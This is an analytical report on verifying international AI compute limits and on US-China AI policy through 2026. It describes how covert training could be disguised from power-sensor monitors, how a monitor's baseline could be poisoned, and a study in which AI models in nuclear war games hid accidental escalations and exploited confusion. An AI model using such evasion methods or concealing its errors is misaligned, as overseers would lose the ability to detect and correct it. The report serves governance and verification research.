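Suppose a company wants to secretly train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, on 10,000 chips. If it bought new chips for an undeclared site, they would leave the factory but never arrive at a registered site, and inspectors could notice they were missing before training began. If it used old, unregistered chips, the first sign would probably be a building with unusual cooling equipment and a 10 MW power supply.

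At a declared site, the company could ask for permission to train, which inspectors would refuse, or pretend that the chips were serving customers. Inspectors might then notice the training in the site's power use or in the traffic between chips, or they might rerun the declared work and find that it did not match the records. An employee might also report the training to them at any stage.

The table also shows that a cluster of 100 chips, which fits in a shipping container, would exceed the draft's limit in four months. Methods that find only large sites could catch a run of 10²⁶ operations but not one slightly above 10²⁴.

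### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three producers of high-bandwidth memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.) Tracking would show how many new chips exist and where they went, but not what they compute. It would also expose chipmakers' output and customers, which are mostly commercial secrets. Factory inspections and serial numbers are available now, but governments would still have to build an international system around them.

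Older chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Plan A relies on a more optimistic estimate, that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Even then, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million would remain untraced.

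Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission, and they reveal only what is visible from above. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW but missed all four that used less.

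Electricity records could help find large computing sites, but power companies would have to cooperate, and a steady 10 MW load could also be a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is trying to hide it. A site of 100,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

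Inspectors can determine what is inside a known building. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, they could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. But as with nuclear inspections, they may learn more than whether the site complies. MIRI's draft treaty lets governments rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and admit fewer foreigners. This would make the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but would also give a cheater an obvious place to train a banned model.

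### Working out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference). Much recent research is about telling the two apart from outside. Each training step ends with an update to the model, and this update leaves a recognisable pattern in the chip's power draw.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of readings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on AI models it had not encountered. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had learned only from the other disguises. The fourth mixed small training updates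 into a stream of inference, and the program detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

A detector that learns from known ways of hiding AI training may miss new ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded the current drawn by an H200 chip doing only permitted work, then flagged readings that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But 10,000 chips with the same error rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings.

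Kimpson's method also needs a recording of the permitted work alone, because inspectors use part of it to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It still raised no alarm on permitted work and still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. An operator could cause this by secretly training a model while inspectors made the recording.

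A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be less intrusive than a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm and found that it would identify at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

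The disguise varies the amount of work in each step, which makes learning less efficient. In small-scale training, a developer needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If the penalty were the same for a large run, the company in the example would need 7 to 14 months instead of 4. These results still need testing at a real data centre, where other regular loads could trigger the alarm.

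Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the data and the number format, so inspectors have to accept a range of readings for the same declared work. Suppose a site can perform 100 operations and declares 50. If inspectors know that each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, they have to accept any total from 50 to 70 units. An operator whose declared work uses only 50 units can then use another 20 without being detected, enough for 25 hidden operations at 0.8 units each.

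In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work power readings could miss. In the worst case, the readings cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9 per cent. Even that share of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

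These sensors have been demonstrated on single chips, not in working data centres. They also involve the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and even users' text. Detailed readings from every chip could therefore help a rival spy, while a slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less.

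### Running the work again

Inspectors could also ask an operator for a log of everything its chips do, then rerun a random sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. This would show whether the log was accurate, but not whether it was complete.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would fill part of this gap. The device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where the data would be checked without the inspectors seeing them. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, checking 3,200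 at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

The device is meant to stop anyone from sending a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the training itself. It works only if inspectors also make sure that nobody carries the model out on a disk or installs another connection. The device is only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

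Software for re-running AI work is more developed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets a customer check selected blocks of a provider's training or inference in protected memory. To help verify a treaty, such a system would have to withstand a hostile government.

### Checks built into chips

Chips could do some of the monitoring, which would reduce the need for visits. Nvidia chips already report their temperature, power use and memory use, among other things. Collecting these readings takes almost no extra computing, and they reveal nothing directly about a developer's data or code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the disguised workloads that were hardest to identify.

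But an operator that controls the software can fake the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this, and current chips are far from able to. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little trustworthy data and that well-resourced adversaries can modify the chips. Makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to withstand physical attacks, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), and new security features take years to develop.

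Chips could also be used to help verify their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a method for enforcing export controls in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. This reveals little beyond the chip's rough location. But MIRI warns that a capable attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and have another device reply in its place.

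Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand covert cheating by a state. They hope that governments already tracking existing chips could add these features to them within another year or two. In the meantime, their draft relies on inspectors, external sensors and, if those are not enough, switching the chips off. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that current chips are insecure, though an expensive one for the chips' owners.

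### What insiders could reveal

A hidden project needs staff, any of whom could reveal a site that satellites had missed. Whistleblower programmes already exist in other industries, and governments could extend them to AI at little cost. However, the absence of a whistleblower does not prove compliance, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Interviews and defections can also expose secrets unrelated to any violation.

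Insiders matter most for verifying limits on research, because research may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and the group critical to progress at perhaps a few hundred, so governments could follow many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and inspectors can monitor that compute too.

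The same paper expects AI to automate much of this research, which would weaken both checks. Fewer people would know about a secret project, and the AI systems doing the research would be running inference, which the draft permits. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI. There is less reason for that doubt now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. Inspectors who can only tell training from inference would therefore miss a growing share of the work that the draft is meant to stop.

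### How long a full system would take

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined which AI agreements states could verify. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that:

- developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
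- better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Harack and colleagues concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, but could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. With a serious effort, states could probably verify such rules within about five years. One approach would require major investment in new data-centre hardware built only for verification, and in a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to examine sensitive records privately.

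Harack and colleagues were much more doubtful about weapons and other mobile devices that use AI, and expected only limited verification of them even after five years of work. Such devices are hard to monitor from a fixed site, and few armies would let a rival examine the software that controls them.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They would accept inspectors with constant access to the chips, and would rather shut a data centre down than leave its use in doubt. Harack and colleagues want checks that states would tolerate even at their most secret sites and that let the chips keep running. Most governments would probably insist on something closer to Harack and colleagues' standard, which makes the five-year estimate more relevant.

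On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

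According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the letter asks for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also talked with the White House about building such tools. The letter does not commit any company to accept limits, but it makes it harder to argue that the industry would never tolerate the kind of preparation Baker had recommended on the basis of nuclear history.

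### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Even a good verification system would probably miss some chips a government had hidden before the agreement or smuggled afterwards. Supporters of limits reply that a hidden stock loses its value as chips wear out and become outdated, as long as inspectors track new ones. They can also point to the Plan A estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade.

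Better algorithms weaken this reply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The company in the example could then train it in the same four months with 100 chips in a container instead of 10,000 in a large building. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

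Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work fairly well in that case, and that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Of the eight proposals they compared, four set a maximum size for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the gap between the strictest and loosest limits equals about six years of progress. A ban on research into better algorithms could slow that progress, but it is among the hardest parts of MIRI's draft to verify.

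### Civilian and military uses in the same building

Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2025 that arms control is unworkable for AI because its civilian and military uses are so mixed. Under the general argument in their 2023 paper, rivals would need close inspections to detect cheating because AI's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Those inspections would expose many secrets because AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

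The sensors and hashes described above are meant to avoid this problem by showing inspectors little beyond whether a site complies. They may succeed for ordinary commercial data centres. They are less likely to satisfy a government whose military data centre runs secret work on the same kind of chips, because even knowing when the chips are busy could help an enemy. Exempting military sites would not solve the problem, since a state that wanted to cheat would do it there.

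As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe proposed a cartel of states and firms. Because the supply chain is concentrated, a cartel could decide who receives advanced chips and cut off buyers who break its rules. This would need fewer inspections, because refusing to sell a chip is easier than monitoring it for years. But a cartel can discipline its customers more easily than its strongest members. If China stayed out, it would have even more reason to expand its own chip industry. If it joined, China and the United States would each still want to know what the other was doing with its share of the chips.

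### Which promises a rival could check

On the evidence available in late 2026, the main commitments differ widely in how well a rival could verify them.

| Commitment | When it could be credible | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more very large data centres | Now | Satellites |
| Keep declared chips switched off | Now | Inspectors and power meters |
| Register new chips and house them at declared sites | Within months of an agreement | Access to factories in both countries |
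| Use declared chips for customers but not for large training runs | In roughly two to five years | Sensors proven in real data centres, and trusted ways to re-run work |
| Keep no hidden clusters of a few hundred chips | Not with known methods | Finding sites that look like ordinary buildings |
| Stop AI systems from doing banned research | Not with known methods | Examining what models are asked to do, without exposing secrets |
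| Limit the use of AI in weapons | Probably not | Access to military software |

A promise can be credible without perfect verification if a rival is likely enough to detect a breakout in time to respond. A meter that exposed a disguised run at a declared site within a day would leave almost all of the 12-month response window in Gan's model. A hidden cluster could go undetected for the whole window, but one with 100 chips would achieve little in that time unless algorithms improved a great deal.

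Most of the commitments that states can verify now are limits on the amount of compute. Because such limits protect the response window, they could be valuable even before inspectors can reliably tell what each chip is doing. But they restrict harmless commercial work as much as dangerous training. Better verification would let governments relax the limits on ordinary uses, so a state that values those uses has a reason to invest in verification before deciding whether to sign an agreement.

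## War games and simulated crises

Better verification would give governments the option of negotiated restraint, but leaders would still have to prefer it to racing or attacking. Researchers study such choices with war games, in which players act as leaders and respond to a simulated crisis. Most players have been people, but researchers now also use AI models, which lets them run many more games.

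### Games with human players

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the American president's senior security advisers, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*. The players are policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, drew on ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of sessions in the hundreds, probably because it includes later ones.

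*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of the scenario closest to the choice between strength and restraint. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that being first to build AGI would give a country an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

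Formal models of AI races give each country a single estimate of the prize for coming first and the danger of rushing. But Predd and colleagues found that players advising the same president disagreed, so a government's choice could depend on which advisers it listened to. The players also wanted better ways to check technical claims, including the American company's claim to have built AGI.

Everyone in these sessions played an American official, so nobody could accept, refuse or break an agreement on China's behalf. The exercises help explain why a government might seek an agreement, but they don't show whether it would last.

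Games with rival teams, such as the exercises in which Abecassis saw frequent sabotage, come closer. In Intelligence Rising, four or more teams play governments and technology companies in a race to advanced AI. Facilitators who had run 43 of these games over four years found that international agreements and challenges to their robustness were recurring themes. The game is also meant to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, which may make them more willing to cooperate than officials would be.

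To test a compute agreement, designers could run a game in which two teams can secretly break out of it and inspectors sometimes fail to notice. They could then vary the chance of detection and see whether players stop cheating when it reaches around 32 per cent, as Gan's model predicts.

Survey experiments can reach far more people than war games can. Researchers show different versions of a scenario to randomly chosen groups, so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the detail they changed. Studies of past arms races could not isolate a single detail in this way. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. People might react differently to a rival building data centres than to one making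 nuclear threats.

### A nuclear crisis played by AI models

Governments are already exploring the use of AI advice in crises. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, describes a fear that defence planners will rely on AI recommendations that are brittle and hard to explain. Payne, of King's College London, tested what AI models choose when they play the leaders rather than advise them.

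The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

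On each turn, a model assesses its opponent and predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which may differ from the announced intention. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigns each action a number but does not show the numbers to the models. Nuclear signalling is 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

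In 20 of the 21 games, at least one model reached 450 or higher. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but the range also includes threats to destroy cities, so models may have actually used nuclear weapons in fewer games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule that simulates accidents raised its choices from 950 and 725. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

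Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with deadlines, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits, it made a limited nuclear strike on the last turn and won. Its reasoning was that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

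In Fearon's theory, a declining state attacks for a similar reason. A government that believed its rival would have superintelligence within a year might see that as a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from those without, and Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of stakes.

### Whether credibility brought stability

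Payne measured credibility by whether a player's recent actions matched its announced intentions and by whether it followed through on its stated goals and threats. Claude acted roughly as announced on 72 per cent of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75 per cent and Gemini on 50 per cent. On both measures, opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible about half the time, and Gemini about a quarter of the time.

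The games in which each model played a copy of itself went as follows.

| Players | Credibility | First nuclear move | Length | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claudes | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns | A rising power challenges a declining one |
| Two GPT-5.2s | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns | Allies watch to see whether their leader backs down |
| Two Geminis | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns | A contest over minerals, with a deadline |

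Payne argues from the Claude game that a conflict can speed up when both sides' threats are highly credible, because each side believes the other and escalates instead of backing down. Payne describes Claude's move on turn 4 as nuclear use, but it appears to have been signalling, with the first strike on turn 5. The two GPT-5.2s never used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns, and their game ended in stalemate. Their "nuclear" move on turn 6 can only have been signalling, because neither side went beyond that level.

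One highly credible pair reached nuclear strikes within five turns, while the other avoided them. The least credible pair made its first nuclear move earlier than any other pair. These results show that credibility does not guarantee stability, at least under these rules. They do not show that it makes conflict more likely.

Each pair played only one game, so the results cannot separate the effect of credibility from that of the scenario, the model or luck. The Claudes' instructions, unlike the GPT-5.2s', described the crisis as the rising power's moment to challenge the established order. Even with identical scenarios, if every pair had a 50% chance of using nuclear weapons, there would be a 50% chance that exactly one of the two credible pairs did.

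A researcher would need about two dozen games of each kind to distinguish a true rate of 80 per cent from one of 40 per cent. The games would also have to include more models, since more games of Claude against itself would only improve the estimate for Claude.

Payne also compares three pairs of models in the scenario where allies are watching. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game, Claude and GPT-5.2 reached 575 in a 19-turn game, and two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at 125. The choice of players seems to have mattered a great deal, but credibility explains little of the difference, because the two pairs that included GPT-5.2 were both highly credible and behaved very differently.

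These results challenge deterrence theory less than they seem to, because the theory is about conditional threats. A player that announces an attack and then attacks would score well on the first of Payne's measures, but it gives its opponent no reason to stop. GPT-5.2 scored well in the open-ended games by announcing restraint and then showing it, and its opponents took advantage. Payne also notes that GPT-5.2 had earned credibility for passivity, not for its threats.

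The count of failed threats has a similar problem. Of 285 conditional threats, 27 per cent led the opponent to step down on the next turn, and Payne treats the rest as failures. But an opponent that stayed put may have been deterred from going further. The 27 per cent should also be compared with the rate at which opponents stepped down after turns when nobody made a threat. If that rate were only 15 per cent, threats would have nearly doubled it.

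### What the rules reward

Some of the results follow from the scoring rules. On each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that is 5 points ahead wins. A player that holds back while its opponent escalates therefore loses territory, whatever its reputation. This helps explain why GPT-5.2's restraint failed in the open-ended games.

The game between the two Claudes shows how much the scoring can matter. On turn 5, one of them was 3.95 points behind. On turn 7, it threatened to destroy its opponent's cities (850) while the opponent made a lesser nuclear threat (350), and it won the game. Under the rules, a threat against cities counts as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Without the earlier nuclear strike, the two threats would have counted equally and neither side would have gained territory from them. In a real crisis,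 a threat gains territory only if the other government decides to give it up.

The rules also leave out most of what makes nuclear war frightening. Nuclear attacks reduce both sides' forces, but players lose no points for dead civilians or ruined cities. A model that destroys its opponent's cities can still win, unless both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. Human players face no real losses either. Someone who recommends confronting China in a two-hour RAND game may be bolder, or more willing to experiment, than an official whose family lives in a target city.

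The wording of the scenarios also influences how players act. In one scenario, the models read that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". This assumes a first-strike advantage, which Fearon doubted was common. A game that begins with this assumption can show how a model responds to it, but not how often leaders would believe it.

The models may also be imitating their training data, which included a large literature on Cold War strategy. The two fictional leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions, and that they kept their styles when they switched sides. This shows that the descriptions did not determine the outcome, but not that the models reasoned independently of the Cold War texts, since each could have imitated them in its own way.

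Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters may prefer peaceful language. If so, the result is stronger evidence of how a company trained its model than of how states behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released new models, which may play differently. Models are also a doubtful substitute for people. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a crisis scenario involving the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to its framing.

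### Finding what formal models leave out

Simulations are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. In 18 of Payne's 21 games, for example, accidents built into the rules raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the player responsible knew the escalation was unintended. No model told its opponent, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents as deliberate, and some players tried to exploit the confusion.

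Gan's model leaves out such misunderstandings. During a real pause, a company might start a banned training run without its government's knowledge, or a faulty sensor might report one that never happened. The accused government would need a way to prove its innocence, and the other side would need time to check. Negotiators could rehearse both steps before signing an agreement.

Exercises with human players can also reveal practical gaps. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, whereas in a formal model both sides already know the value of winning.

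AI players also make it practical to collect large samples. Before the nuclear games, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from models playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this left them much worse off. Players facing the same payoffs can thus behave very differently, which would not show up in a formal model with identical, perfectly rational players.

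Researchers could test the rules of the nuclear games by running hundreds of games in which a side that holds back keeps its territory, and hundreds more in which it loses territory, as in the original games. If credible players avoided war only under the first rule, the penalty for restraint, rather than credibility, would have caused the fighting.

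## What the United States and China have done, 2022 to December 2026

Since 2022, the American and Chinese governments have each tried to strengthen their own position in AI. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, while China has made its own chips and used its control of rare earths as leverage. The two governments have also held talks about the risks of AI and made several promises, none of which limits compute.

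### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

The first rule limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for China with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal summary of the October 2023 revision, explains that BIS switched to measuring performance density. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through intermediaries.

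The purpose of the controls also broadened. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) judged that BIS's main concern was by then preserving American leadership in AI. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* described the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry. China could in principle reassure a rival worried only about weapons by letting it check that chips stayed out of the armed forces, but it has no similar way to reassure a rival that wants to stay ahead.

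The Trump administration loosened some of these controls. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, risked violating American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

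The largest concession came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters had to show that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against misuse through remote access. Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips the day after the revision (Mayer Brown, 2026).

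Within months the administration tightened controls again. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The concern, according to Quartz (2026), was that Chinese developers might have bought Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In June the government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by mid-July the government had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

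### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule meant to ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

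Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together and that the rule also applies to chips already abroad if their use changes. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

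The threshold allows modest projects but not leading ones. At the rate Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, but more than four years to perform 10²⁶. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that sites count as linked if they share workloads, so a Chinese company could rent smaller blocks from several unconnected data centres but would cross the threshold if it used them together for one large training run.

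A block of 750 chips is far too small for satellites to find, so BIS relies on paperwork. Suppliers must keep records of a data centre's customers and those customers' owners, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. BIS also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will end up with Chinese users. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly. These records resemble the chip register that a compute agreement would need, but they do not cover data centres in the United States or China.

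BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the official case for such controls on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his argument that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

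### China's response

China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. President Xi Jinping presents the rivalry as one that can benefit both countries. In September, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that Xi wanted to keep competition within bounds and wanted the United States to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips.

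Yet China bought few H200 chips when the United States offered them. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects experts' views on the May 2026 summit. In it, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing delayed purchases while officials debated whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. China's leading AI companies wanted them, especially for work that domestic chips could not do. Security officials would accept them only as a stopgap. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS adds that Nvidia's chips would make China dependent on factories in Taiwan. In November Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", and thought China was probably many years behind in making chips.

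China has turned down chips that its own companies want, and that sacrifice shows its priorities more reliably than official statements do. China had pursued self-reliance for years before 2022, but US export controls probably made the goal more urgent. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies to build a complete AI industry of their own. If they succeed, the United States will no longer be able to threaten their supply.

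### Whether the controls slowed China

The controls have clearly been a burden, since Chinese companies rent chips abroad and Xi has asked for relief. It is harder to say how far they have held back Chinese AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and found that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

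Neither figure directly measures the gap between the two countries. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers may too. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though export controls do not limit Amazon's access to chips. Both figures therefore depend on what companies choose to publish as well as on the chips they can buy.

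Even an exact figure would not show what the chip controls achieved. In the simple version of Gan's model, the gap stops changing when the follower's own research and its learning from the leader together match the leader's speed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader advances 1 unit a month and learning closes 13 per cent of the gap each month. The table shows what would happen if chip controls halved the speed of the follower's own research.

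| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's own research, in units a month | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gap while both countries advance | 4.5 months | 6 months |
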